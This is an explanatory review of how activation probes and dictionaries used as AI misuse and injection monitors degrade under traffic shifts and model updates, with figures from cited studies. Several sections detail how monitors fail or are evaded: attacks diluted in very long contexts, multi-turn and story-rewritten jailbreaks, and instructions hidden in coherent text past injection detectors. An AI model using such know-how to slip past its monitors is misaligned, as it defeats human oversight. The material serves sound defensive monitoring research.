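# Rechecking interpretability tools as deployment traffic and model versions change

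## What is validated when a probe or dictionary is validated?

A large language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for every token, often thousands of numbers long. These vectors are the model's activations. Interpretability is the study of what such internal quantities represent, and developers now use some of its methods as tools, for example to detect a request for help with a cyberattack before the model answers it. Developers fit and test such a tool on one version of one model, with one sample of text. After the model is updated and its users bring it new work, anyone still relying on the tool needs to know how far the original test results still apply.

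This question matters in practice because companies now run these tools on real users. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report that their research informed the misuse detectors Google has deployed in user-facing versions of its Gemini models. Much of the appeal is low cost. The model computes its activations anyway, so reading them adds almost nothing to the bill, while checking every request with a second, equally capable model could double it. It is less clear whether any company leaves such a detector unchanged when it replaces the underlying model. Shire and Kim (2026) study that situation in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, but they assume it occurs and make no claim about any deployed system.

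### Probes and dictionaries

A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that researchers train on activations to detect one property, such as a harmful request. Write a for the activation, w for a vector of learned weights and b for a learned constant. The probe's score is

s = w·a + b

and the probe flags the case when s is at or above a threshold T. To train it, researchers run prompts with known labels through the model, record the activations at one layer, and choose the w and b that best separate harmful from benign.

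A working probe has more parts than the formula shows. A prompt has many tokens, so their activations must be combined, most simply by taking the mean. Shire and Kim do this, then rescale each coordinate by the mean and standard deviation it had on the training prompts in the original model, and then apply w and b. To set the threshold T, they score 1,000 benign prompts in the first phase of their study and choose the lowest of those scores that at most 1% of the prompts reach. This is near the tenth-highest score, so about ten prompts determine the threshold. If a developer leaves all of these parts unchanged while the model or the traffic changes, the probe is a frozen tool.

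A dictionary, or sparse autoencoder, has a broader aim than a probe. It is a learned set of directions, few of them active at once, from which one can rebuild any activation approximately. It works in two steps:

f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)  (encoder)

â = W_dec f + b_dec  (decoder)

Here f is the sparse code, a vector much longer than a, with no negative entries and mostly zeros, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Training minimises the reconstruction error, which is the squared distance between a and its reconstruction â (*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, 2025). Either an added penalty or the form of σ keeps the code sparse.

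Each entry of f is a latent. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) audits dictionaries across languages, scripts and rewordings. Each dictionary has 16,384 latents, of which roughly 10 to 20 are active at a time. A person or another language model looks at the texts that activate a latent and writes a label for it. The announcement of Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a public collection of dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models, shows a latent that seems to represent online scams and fraudulent emails. A dictionary passes its tests when it rebuilds activations closely from only a few latents and its labels fit what the latents respond to.

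### Ten test cases

Suppose a developer tests a probe on five benign and five harmful prompts. The benign prompts score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and the harmful prompts score 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10.

With T at 8, the probe flags three of the five harmful prompts and none of the benign ones. Its true-positive rate, the share of harmful prompts it flags, is 60%, and its false-positive rate, the share of benign prompts it flags, is 0%. This pair of rates is the probe's operating point. With T at 5, the probe flags every harmful prompt and also the benign one that scored 7, so the true-positive rate rises to 100% and the false-positive rate to 20%.

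AUROC, the most common summary of a probe's quality, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random benign one, with ties counting half. The ten prompts form 25 harmful–benign pairs. The harmful prompt scores higher in 23 of them, and the other two pair the benign prompt that scored 7 with the harmful prompts that scored 5 and 6, so the AUROC is 23/25, or 0.92. The AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 on average for a random one.

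Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that an operator deploys a score, a rule for aggregating scores and a threshold. The AUROC describes only the ranking. A small change in the model might add 1 to all ten scores. The AUROC would stay at 0.92, but the benign prompt that scored 7 would now score 8, and at the old threshold of 8 the false-positive rate would rise from 0% to 20%.

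### Everything the number depends on

Let P be the distribution of inputs that reach the model, and let φ be the function by which the model turns an input x into an activation φ(x) at the probe's layer. The false-positive rate is then

FPR = Pr( w·φ(x) + b ≥ T ),  with x drawn from the benign part of P.

The true-positive rate has the same form, with x drawn from the harmful part. Here P represents the traffic, φ the model, w and b the tool, and T the threshold. Validation measures all four together, so the result may not hold once any of them changes. A dictionary's average reconstruction error likewise depends on P, φ and the dictionary's weights.

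The tool receives the activations φ(x), not the input x, so its test applies to the distribution of activations that one particular model produces on inputs drawn from P. This is the reference distribution. Drift is any later change in the distribution of activations, and it can come from a change in P or in φ.

Gao makes a related point about monitors of AI agents, tying each claim about a monitor to a "contract" with eight fields, including the property the monitor targets, when it reads the model, the unit for which an alarm is counted (such as a prompt or a whole task), and the population used to set the threshold. If any field changes, the old result carries over only under an extra assumption that someone has to defend. Gao sets model updates aside as a separate but similar problem.

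The way people build dictionaries shows that each one depends on its model. Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of each Gemma 3 model, and every dictionary trained on a pretrained model has a counterpart fine-tuned for the chat version, according to the team's post *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. The whole collection required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters, so the team would probably not have made separate versions for the chat models without a reason.

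### What changes after deployment

The table groups common changes by where they act. A scaffold is software that gives a model tools and memory and calls it repeatedly, so that it works as an agent.

| Change | Acts on | Effect on what the tool reads |
|---|---|---|
| New tools | P | Web pages, logs and code enter the context, though no user typed them |
| New scaffold | P | Plans and stored notes enter the context; one task may hold many calls, each a chance for a false alarm |
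| New languages | P | The same request arrives in words absent from the test sample |
| Longer contexts | P | A harmful sentence counts for less in an average over more tokens |
| New chat template | P, often along with φ | The same message arrives inside different surrounding text |
| New weights | φ | The same text produces different vectors |
| Lower numerical precision | φ | The same text produces vectors with rounding errors |

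In practice, a new release can change the input text as well as the weights, because developers often revise the chat template, the fixed text that software wraps around a user's message. Among the updates that Shire and Kim study, Llama 3.1 adds a default block of system text that Llama 3 lacked, and Qwen2.5 rewords the one in Qwen2. Seven of their 18 numbered pairs of models also differ in configuration. For instance, one release of Mistral-7B-Instruct changed how the model encodes token positions and removed a limit on how far back its attention reaches. A probe's misfires after such a release could be caused by any of these changes, and Shire and Kim do not try to separate the change of input text from the change of weights.

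Changes in φ and changes in P are even harder to separate in agents. An agent's earlier outputs become part of its later inputs, so new weights change φ directly and also change P, because the new model writes different plans and calls different tools.

Some changes in a model's activations have almost no effect on a probe's false-positive rate. Shire and Kim ran one Mistral model, with the same weights, on two types of graphics processor. The activations matched exactly at only one of the 17 layers they compared. At every layer, the probe's false-positive rate on the second processor was between 0.9995 and 1.0029 times its rate on the first.

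### Three kinds of shift

Statisticians had terms for such changes well before language models. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines dataset shift as any difference between training and use in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. For a probe, the input is the activation a, and the label y is harmful or benign.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of a while the relation of label to input, P(y|a), stays fixed. For example, a probe might flag 10% of benign questions about computer security and 0.5% of all other benign prompts. If security questions make up 5% of benign traffic, the overall false-positive rate is about 1%. If a new coding product raises their share to 30%, the rate rises to 3.35%, even though the model, the probe and the meaning of "harmful" have not changed. New tools, new languages and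 longer contexts can also cause this kind of shift.

Prior shift is a change in how common each label is, while the distribution of activations within each class stays the same. It doesn't change the AUROC or the operating point, but it changes the fraction of flags that are correct. Test sets are often balanced, with as many harmful cases as benign. On such a set, a probe with a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1% is correct in about 99% of its flags. In traffic where one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, the same probe raises about 108 flags per 10,000 prompts, and eight of them are correct.

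Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and label. It can happen when a company changes how inputs should be labeled by revising its policy on what counts as harmful. Shire and Kim kept successive releases of Llama Guard, a text classifier for unsafe content, out of their main comparison because the list of hazards had changed along with the model.

Changing the model's weights can have the same effect on a frozen probe, even if nobody has redefined anything. In a toy model with two-number activations, suppose harmful prompts land at (1, 0) and benign ones at (0, 1). A probe that subtracts the second number from the first, with its threshold at zero, separates them perfectly. If an update swaps the two coordinates, the prompts and their labels stay the same and the new model distinguishes them just as well, but the probe flags every benign prompt and misses every harmful one.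 P(y|a) has reversed. If half the prompts are harmful, the overall distribution of activations is unchanged, so checking only that distribution would not reveal the problem.

Real updates are milder, but there is evidence that they move the direction a probe depends on. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) compared frozen probes with probes retrained on the updated model. Retraining recovered most of the lost performance, so the information had survived the update but was largely misaligned with the old probe direction w. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) simulates three forms this movement could take: random noise to represent training noise or rounding, a shift along one fixed direction to represent fine-tuning, and a rotation to represent a change of architecture. Matching each movement to a cause is a modelling choice, and an actual update may combine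 all three.

Most updates will also shift the distribution of *a* itself, which makes them mixed cases. Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered mixed cases rare and impossible to solve. People who monitor models today are less likely to call them rare. *Distribution Shift*, from the documentation of the data-evaluation library DataEval, says that real shifts often involve all three types at once. The pessimism about solving mixed cases applies only partly to model updates. In ordinary dataset shift, nobody can observe the same case under both distributions, but after a model update a developer can run stored prompts through both the old model and the new one. The labels remain good because the text has not changed.

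The same problem arose earlier in production machine learning, in systems where one model uses another's output. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) summarized it as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". *Learning Backward Compatible Embeddings* (2022), from Stanford and Amazon, describes teams whose fraud detectors and other models rely on a shared embedding model and become incompatible with it each time its owners retrain it. *Generalized User Representations for Transfer Learning* (2024) describes a strict remedy, in which every downstream model must retrain automatically when an upstream model does. A probe is a downstream model in this sense, though a developer who updates a language model may not think of it as one.

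### Stale and degraded

A tool is stale when the conditions under which it was validated no longer hold. It is degraded when tests show that it performs worse than it did at validation. The move between graphics processors made Shire and Kim's probe technically stale but did not meaningfully degrade it. A release log is enough to show that a tool is stale, but showing that it is degraded requires test cases. Until someone retests a stale probe, "this probe caught 80% of harmful test prompts on the March model" remains true, but "this probe catches 80% of harmful prompts" is unsupported, even if it is correct.

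The literature does not always distinguish these terms. Duan uses "stale" for a measured loss of performance, calling a probe stale if its AUROC started at 0.75 or higher and then either fell by at least 0.05 or ended below 0.70. The choice of measure also matters. When all ten scores in the earlier example rose by 1, the false-positive rate went from 0% to 20% but AUROC did not change, so that probe would not count as stale under Duan's criteria.

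## What happens when the traffic changes?

A developer can keep the same model in service for months while its users start giving it new kinds of work. In the notation above, φ, w, b and T stay fixed and only P changes. Researchers have tested probes and similar detectors under several such changes. In some cases the detectors performed almost as well as before, and in others they missed nearly every attack.

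### Longer contexts and longer conversations

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and deliberately tested the probes on inputs unlike the training data. The training set held short prompts and multi-turn conversations, some harmful and some benign. The validation set, which they used to choose each probe's threshold, held only short prompts. The test set added very long prompts and jailbreaks, which are rewordings meant to get a harmful request past a model's safeguards. The team built long attacks by placing a harmful request before, after or among the contents of several code repositories. The benign long prompts, built similarly from ordinary coding requests, averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

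A linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 13.69% of short attacks, 63.32% of multi-turn attacks and 99.13% of long-context attacks. It missed most multi-turn attacks even though the training set included such conversations, in which an attacker opens with harmless or ambiguous questions and escalates over several turns.

Averaging scores across tokens explains how a probe can fail almost completely on long inputs. Suppose 50 harmful tokens score 9 each, every other token scores −1, and the threshold is 0. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the mean is 4, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the mean is about −0.999, barely above the −1 of an entirely benign prompt, so the probe doesn't flag it.

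An attention probe replaces the plain mean with a weighted one and learns to give more weight to tokens that look relevant. It still missed 87.88% of the long-context attacks. The weights must sum to one, so enough unimportant tokens can outweigh a few important ones. If each of the 50 harmful tokens gets 150 times the weight of an ordinary token, they make up over 99% of the total weight in the 100-token prompt but less than 1% in the 900,000-token prompt.

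A probe can avoid this dilution by taking the highest token score instead of an average, but then any benign token can trigger a false alarm. If one benign token in a million reaches the threshold, a 1,000-token prompt contains 0.001 such tokens on average and a 900,000-token prompt contains 0.9. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, two of the maximum-based probes caught every long-context attack but flagged 43.97% and 82.14% of the benign long prompts.

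| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long-context attacks missed | Benign long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (linear probe) | 13.69% | 63.32% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted mean | 9.98% | 35.91% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Highest moving average (linear probe) | 11.37% | 5.41% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Highest token, using a probe trained with attention weights | 8.35% | 2.70% | 0.0% | 43.97% |
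| Highest token, in a version with 20 sets of weights | 9.51% | 20.85% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Highest ten-token window | 8.58% | 26.25% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention-weighted mean, trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 29.34% | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The team selected the ten-token-window probe for further work. It computes an attention-weighted average within every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest result. A harmful phrase can fill such a window no matter how long the prompt is, while a single stray token has less effect. This solved most of the length problem, but the probe still missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks and 42.46% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

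Developers could have predicted almost none of this from tests on short prompts. The attention probe and the selected probe missed similar shares of short attacks, 9.98% and 8.58%, but their miss rates on long attacks differed by a factor of 29. A developer whose product starts to accept longer inputs therefore needs long test cases, because a good result on the old test set is weak evidence of how a probe will perform on long inputs.

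Training on long prompts also works. It cut the attention probe's miss rate on long-context attacks from 87.88% to 1.34%, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the accelerators' memory, so the team had to keep moving them in and out. Testing on long prompts should cost much less, because it takes one pass over the data, while training took 1,000.

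### Agents and tools

Gao tested activation monitors for agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools and some tool results contain an attacker's instructions. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B. At the agent's first call after reading those instructions, each monitor predicted whether the agent would do what the attacker wanted.

Gao ran each case ten times, because agents behave differently from run to run. A case counted as detected if the monitor flagged at least one attempt in which the agent obeyed the attacker, and as a false alarm if it flagged at least one safe attempt. Gao set the thresholds on 100 cases with safe attempts, enough for a 5% threshold by Gao's own bound, and then tested them on different user tasks.

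The monitor with the best ranking used the mean activation over the whole request. Its AUROC over single attempts was 0.92, but at the threshold meant for 5% false alarms it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. At the 10% threshold it detected four and raised no false alarms, which suggests that both thresholds were too high for the new tasks.

Other monitors instead raised too many false alarms. One that read only the last token's activation, at a threshold meant for 10% false alarms, raised them in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%) and detected 20 of the 38 harmful cases. One that combined activations with the visible text raised false alarms in 15 cases (20.0%) and detected 22 of the harmful ones. Gao calculates that the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2% if the calibration and test cases had come from the same population. The model and the type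 of attack were the same in both sets, so the new user tasks are the most likely cause. The problem doesn't seem specific to activations, because a monitor that used only the visible text, tool information and a larger model's forecasts also had a false alarm rate of 20.0%.

These samples are small. Gao had set a minimum of 40 harmful cases in advance and labels the AgentDojo result as insufficiently supported. Each case was attempted ten times to stress-test systems that retry, so the percentages don't estimate the rates an operator would see if an agent ran each task once.

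A new scaffold can also multiply false alarms without changing any activations. Suppose a developer validates a probe on single calls and finds a false-positive rate of p. The new scaffold makes n calls per task, and a person reviews any task in which the probe raises an alarm. The probe stays silent on one benign call with probability 1 − p. If the calls are independent, it stays silent on all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the false-positive rate per task is

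R = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 5%, R is 22.6% for five calls, 40.1% for ten and 64.2% for twenty. A developer who moves from single calls to a ten-call scaffold would see false alarms on 40% of benign tasks, even though the probe's scores and AUROC per call have not changed.

Calls within one task are unlikely to be independent, because they share much of their context. Gao points out that without any assumption about dependence, R can lie anywhere between p and np, which for ten calls means between 5% and 50%. If false alarms tend to occur together in the same tasks, R will be below the 40% expected under independence. An operator should measure R on whole tasks, since per-call data can't determine it.

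The operator could raise the threshold to compensate. To keep the false alarm rate at 5% per task over ten independent calls, the operator would have to lower the rate per call to about 0.51%, and the probe would then miss more harmful calls. Detection per task might fall by less, because the probe has several chances to catch a harmful task if the harm is visible in more than one call.

### New languages

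Researchers disagree about how well a harmfulness probe carries over to languages with little training data. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) give the more optimistic account. They computed a harmfulness direction from ten languages common on the web by subtracting the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, then tested it on 23 languages in three models. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in the common languages but only 43.9% in six low-resource ones, including Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba. The direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the low-resource languages, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most cases.

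However, harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages than in common ones, so a threshold set on the common languages often fitted badly. Resetting it with one or two labelled examples of each class in the new language often helped. This suggests that the scores still contain the information needed to separate the classes, and that most of the drop in performance comes from the threshold.

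Balani and Panda (2026) argue in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* that this result depends on harmless prompts that are too easy to recognize. They trained probes only on English prompts and tested them in nine other languages under two conditions. In the easy condition, the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions that look nothing like the harmful ones. In the hard condition, they came from XSTest, a collection whose safe prompts are worded much like its unsafe ones. The table gives the AUROC for some of the languages on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

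| Language | Easy harmless prompts | Hard harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

A second model, Aya-Expanse-8B, showed a similar pattern, with an AUROC of 0.547 for Amharic in the hard condition. A team that checked its probe in Swahili with obviously harmless prompts would see an AUROC of 0.99 and might conclude that nothing was wrong.

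Each condition had its own English probe, trained on its own prompts and at its own layer, so the comparison is evidence only that a probe trained to make a fine distinction in English carries over worse than one trained to make a coarse distinction. Poor translation could account for some of the loss, since Balani and Panda translated all the prompts by machine. When they translated the prompts back into English to check, Telugu and Vietnamese came out about equally well, but Telugu lost 0.208 of AUROC between the two conditions and Vietnamese only 0.019. The way models split text into tokens could also contribute. Qwen uses about eight tokens in Telugu for each English word and about one in Mandarin. With only nine languages, the data can't separate this effect from that of the amount of training text in each language.

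Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured the size of the signal instead of the ranking. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful prompts into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For each language, the team took the difference between the average harmful and average safe activation and calculated how much of the English difference it retained. Most pairs of language and model retained under 10%. The clearest exception was Swahili on Llama, at about 27%.

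A small signal can still rank prompts well if scores vary little within each class, so most of these figures are compatible with those of Aziz and colleagues. Some are harder to reconcile. For Amharic on Llama, for example, the retained share was −7.4%, so harmful prompts scored lower on average than safe ones. The two teams used different prompts, different source languages and, for Llama, different layers, and any of these might explain the conflict. Until someone resolves it, a developer has little reason to assume that an English-trained probe works in Amharic.

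Some tools can also lose accuracy in widely used languages. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested a harmfulness score computed from a model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others. Its AUROC was 0.985 on the original data, 0.802 on Chinese translations and 0.778 on French ones. Balani and Panda's activation probes, by contrast, stayed at 0.96 or above in both languages, even in the hard condition.

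### Benign requests that resemble attacks

Traffic can also change when people in a new profession start using a product. Security researchers and content moderators work with the same material as attackers, and a probe trained on broad categories may respond to the topic more than to the request. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested this with pairs of prompts that share a topic and similar phrasing, one asking for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work. Language models wrote the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed each one by hand.

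Schwarz trained probes for five models on harmful requests and unrelated harmless instructions, set each threshold to catch about 95% of harmful requests, and then kept the probes and thresholds fixed. The AUROC was between 0.996 and 0.999 on broad test data, but fell to between 0.701 and 0.860 on the main set of 70 pairs. On those pairs, the probes still caught at least 94% of the harmful requests, but they also blocked between 69% and 99% of the legitimate ones, including 69 of 70 on one Llama model.

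Moving the threshold did not solve the problem. When Schwarz chose new thresholds on some of the pairs and tested them on others, the average of the two error rates was still between 23% and 33%. Other types of probe, trained on the same broad data, blocked fewer legitimate requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. Probes trained directly on matched pairs did recover the distinction in the three models where Schwarz tried this. The activations therefore contained the information, but training on the broad data had not produced probes that used it.

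Schwarz designed these pairs to be close, so ordinary security work will usually be easier to tell from an attack. Even a small share of requests like these could matter, though. If 2% of benign traffic looked like them and the probe blocked 90% of that share, an overall false-positive rate of 1% would rise to about 2.8%. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) offers some independent support for this concern, since its probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that merely sounded harmful. It also found that a threshold set on one dataset did not transfer to another.

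### Frozen thresholds on reworded and embedded text

Luo and colleagues also measured how well a frozen threshold works when the prompts change. Besides AUROC, they report F1, which combines the true-positive rate and the share of flags that are correct into a number between 0 and 1. On WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests and benign lookalikes, AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.850, while F1 at the old threshold fell much further, from 0.925 to 0.559.

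The threshold does not explain that whole difference, because F1 also depends on how common harmful prompts are, and the two datasets have different mixes. When Luo and colleagues gave both classes equal weight, a threshold chosen on the original data scored 0.790 on WildJailbreak, against 0.796 for the best possible threshold. They also tested a stricter rule that sets the threshold from benign prompts alone to limit false alarms. The old threshold then caught 3% of harmful WildJailbreak prompts, while one set under the same rule using the new data would have caught 25%. So how much a frozen threshold loses depends heavily on how the developer chose it.

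The type of classifier also affected performance on changed inputs and, as with the context-length results, the difference did not show up at validation. Luo and colleagues trained two linear classifiers and one based on decision trees on the same attention measurements. All three had an AUROC of about 0.98 on the original data, but across the shifted datasets the linear ones averaged 0.55 and 0.64, and the tree-based one averaged 0.75.

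One of their controls shows that a recheck can make a broken probe look sound if it applies a new format or language only to the harmful prompts. When they encoded only those prompts, for example in base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits, the probe's AUROC was a respectable 0.85 to 0.89. But a simple measure of character randomness scored at least 0.997 on the same test, so the probe may have been detecting the encoding. When they encoded the benign prompts too, the probe's AUROC dropped to about 0.5.

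In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) ran a similar test on three released detectors of prompt injection, the practice of hiding instructions in text that a model will read. The detectors classify the text itself, so the results are evidence about frozen thresholds in general but not about activations. Biswas set each threshold to flag 1% of 399 benign prompts, so each depended on about four prompts. ProtectAI-v2 then flagged 39.7% of benign emails and tables, and 46.0% of benign prompts that contained words typical of attacks. The larger of two Prompt-Guard-2 models flagged 14.5% and 19.2%, respectively.

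The rate of missed attacks ranged from 1% to 97% across detectors and datasets. Many of these misses were not due to the change in inputs, because the detectors already missed 53% to 84% of attacks on the benchmark where Biswas had set the thresholds. The effect of the change is clearer in a fourth detector, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Biswas prompted to judge whether a text contained an injection and gave a threshold set in the same way. On documents with hidden instructions that changed the model's task, its AUROC was 0.909, yet it missed 80.5% of the attacks and flagged only 0.1% of benign documents. Its scores still ranked attacks above benign documents well, so a lower threshold would have caught many more attacks.

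Biswas also tested whether length alone could hide an instruction. ProtectAI-v2 gave an instruction an average score of 0.007 when it was surrounded by 600 characters of coherent text, and 0.600 when it was surrounded by the same amount of meaningless padding. The content of the surrounding text, rather than its length, hid the instruction from this detector. Kramár and colleagues used real code as the surrounding text in their Gemini tests, so the code might have changed the activations of the harmful tokens as well as outnumbering them. The ten-token-window probe could find most of the attacks from a few neighbouring tokens, which suggests that dilution was the larger factor.

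### Changes that did little damage

Some frozen probes keep working well when traffic changes. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave models a list of eight words, each paired with an action, followed by distracting text and a question about one of the pairs. They trained a probe to read the correct action from the activations at the end of the question. They treated disagreement between the probe and the model as a sign that the model was wrong, and compared how well this signal and the model's own confidence predicted errors.

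They then froze the probes and changed the inputs in one of three ways, using new words, new distracting prose or a different amount of interference. The probes kept their lead in all six models under each change, with an average lead of 0.100 in AUROC (95% confidence interval 0.065 to 0.136). With two changes at once, the probes kept their lead in five of the six models.

This is good evidence that new surface wording doesn't necessarily break a probe, but its relevance to safety monitors is limited. The task is artificial, and its format didn't change. The lead is also a difference between two AUROCs, so it can persist even if both fall, and it doesn't measure performance at a particular threshold. A safety monitor could keep a similar lead over an alternative and still raise far too many false alarms.

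In an example closer to practice from the Gemini study, Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds using benign prompts unrelated to coding, then tested the false-positive rate on short coding prompts alone. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of them, and even the mean linear probe flagged only 1.05%. This change may have done so little harm because both probes were trained partly on coding traffic from another Google product. However, the mean linear probe still missed most multi-turn attacks, even though the same training set included attacks of that kind.

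## How far does a model update move what a probe reads?

Researchers isolate the effect of a model update by running the same labelled prompts through the old and new models and comparing a frozen probe's AUROC on each. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so this comparison can miss a failure. All 18 updates that Shire and Kim studied would have passed an AUROC check, although many moved the false-positive rate well off its target.

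### Quantization and fine-tuning

Duan trained linear probes on two models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then applied twelve updates to the models without changing the probes. Five updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's weights, and sometimes its activations, in fewer bits so that the model takes fewer resources to run. The other seven were fine-tuning. Three used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to add to them: one for general instruction following, one for refusal and safety behaviour, and one for removing personal data from text. Three more merged these corrections permanently into the weights. The last used QLoRA, which trains a correction on top of a quantized model, to teach safety behaviour.

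The probes had four targets: harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data in the prompt, and what Duan calls refusal-compliance, the distinction between unsafe prompts and safe prompts that resemble them. For each target, Duan trained probes on the activation at the prompt's last token in six layers, five times per layer, using a different random subset of the training data each time. A cell is one combination of model, target, update, layer and training run. The full design has 2 × 4 × 12 × 6 × 5 = 2,880 cells. Duan completed 2,520, because three quantized versions were not available for Gemma.

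| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization to 8 or 4 bits (bitsandbytes) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
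| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

At any cutoff from 0.03 to 0.07, not just 0.05, fewer than 7% of the quantized cells have a large drop, compared with more than 35% for every type of fine-tuning. Duan's explanation is that engineers design quantization to keep the model's outputs the same, which tends to keep its activations nearly the same too, whereas fine-tuning has no such constraint.

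Merging the LoRA correction into the weights made almost no difference. The merged and unmerged versions degraded nearly identical sets of cells, so the degradation comes from the change in the weights, not from how the serving software applies it. The random seed used in fine-tuning also seems to matter little, since three safety corrections trained from different seeds had median changes within 0.024 of one another.

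QLoRA's worse result can't be compared directly with LoRA's, because the QLoRA row covers only safety training, while the LoRA row averages over three kinds of training data. The type of data affects the result. In a smaller set of cells, safety-style updates caused most of the damage to the harmfulness probes, and privacy training lowered their AUROC by only 0.017.

The grid's 2,520 cells are also not fully independent, because the five training runs in each group share most of their data. That leaves 504 distinct combinations, all from two fairly small models. The percentages describe this grid well, but they aren't the odds that a given probe will degrade on a given larger model.

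*NeuroFilter* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) gives some evidence that quantization has only a mild effect on a bigger model. Its probes detect requests that try to extract private information from an AI agent. On Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct at 4, 8 and 16 bits, their accuracy was above 90% at all but the earliest layers and 100% at the middle ones. This shows that the signal is present at each precision, but it is weaker evidence that a probe fitted at one precision will work at another.

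### Some targets are more fragile than others

Duan's four targets had very different results under the same updates. The last column below, calculated from Duan's counts, covers only the fine-tuning updates. It gives ranges because Duan does not fully break down by target the 16 large drops after quantization.

| Target | Median AUROC before the update | Median change, all updates | Fell by 0.05 or more, all updates | Fell by 0.05 or more, fine-tuning only |
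|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 82–86% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 50–54% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 31% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 8–12% |

A third of the cells for each target come from quantization, so the overall rates understate the risk from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning one of these models degraded its existing personal-data probe more than four times out of five.

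Duan offers two reasons why the personal-data probes are fragile. First, the probes detect concrete details, such as a phone number, which a model may represent along minor directions that training easily displaces. Second, two of the seven fine-tuning updates retrained how the model handles personal data. But retraining a behavior doesn't always make its probes fragile, because training a model to refuse left the refusal-compliance probes comparatively stable.

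How much a model update degrades a probe may also depend on whether the probe reads the prompt or the model's response. In 12 cells where Duan compared the two, response probes lost 0.082 of AUROC and prompt probes lost 0.030. Results for prompt probes therefore may not apply to developers who monitor what a model writes.

### Has the signal moved or gone?

An update can leave a signal in the model but move it away from the old probe's direction. Duan calls this drift, and contrasts it with erasure, in which the model no longer represents the signal. A developer can tell the two apart by training a new probe on the updated model with the old labelled prompts. If the new probe also fails, the signal is gone, or at least a linear probe can no longer read it.

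Duan ran this test on 42 cells, and the new probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC, though some cells may have recovered much less. At the median rate, if a frozen probe had fallen from 0.95 to 0.85, a new one would reach about 0.948.

How much a frozen probe loses depends partly on how far the update rotates the activations, as a small example shows. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for a harmful prompt and −1 for a benign one, and the second depends on something unrelated, such as length, and is either 4 or −4. A probe with weights (1, 0) reads only the first number and has an AUROC of 1. Now an update rotates every activation by an angle θ. The frozen probe gives an activation that used to be (x, y) the score

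s = x cos θ − y sin θ

At 30° the score is about 0.87x − 0.5y. The two harmful prompts score −1.13 and 2.87, and the two benign ones score −2.87 and 1.13. One of the four harmful–benign pairs is now in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 0.75. At 90° the score is −y, which depends only on length, and the AUROC is 0.5. At every angle, the harmful and benign prompts stay the same distance apart, and a new probe with weights (cos θ, sin θ) ranks them perfectly.

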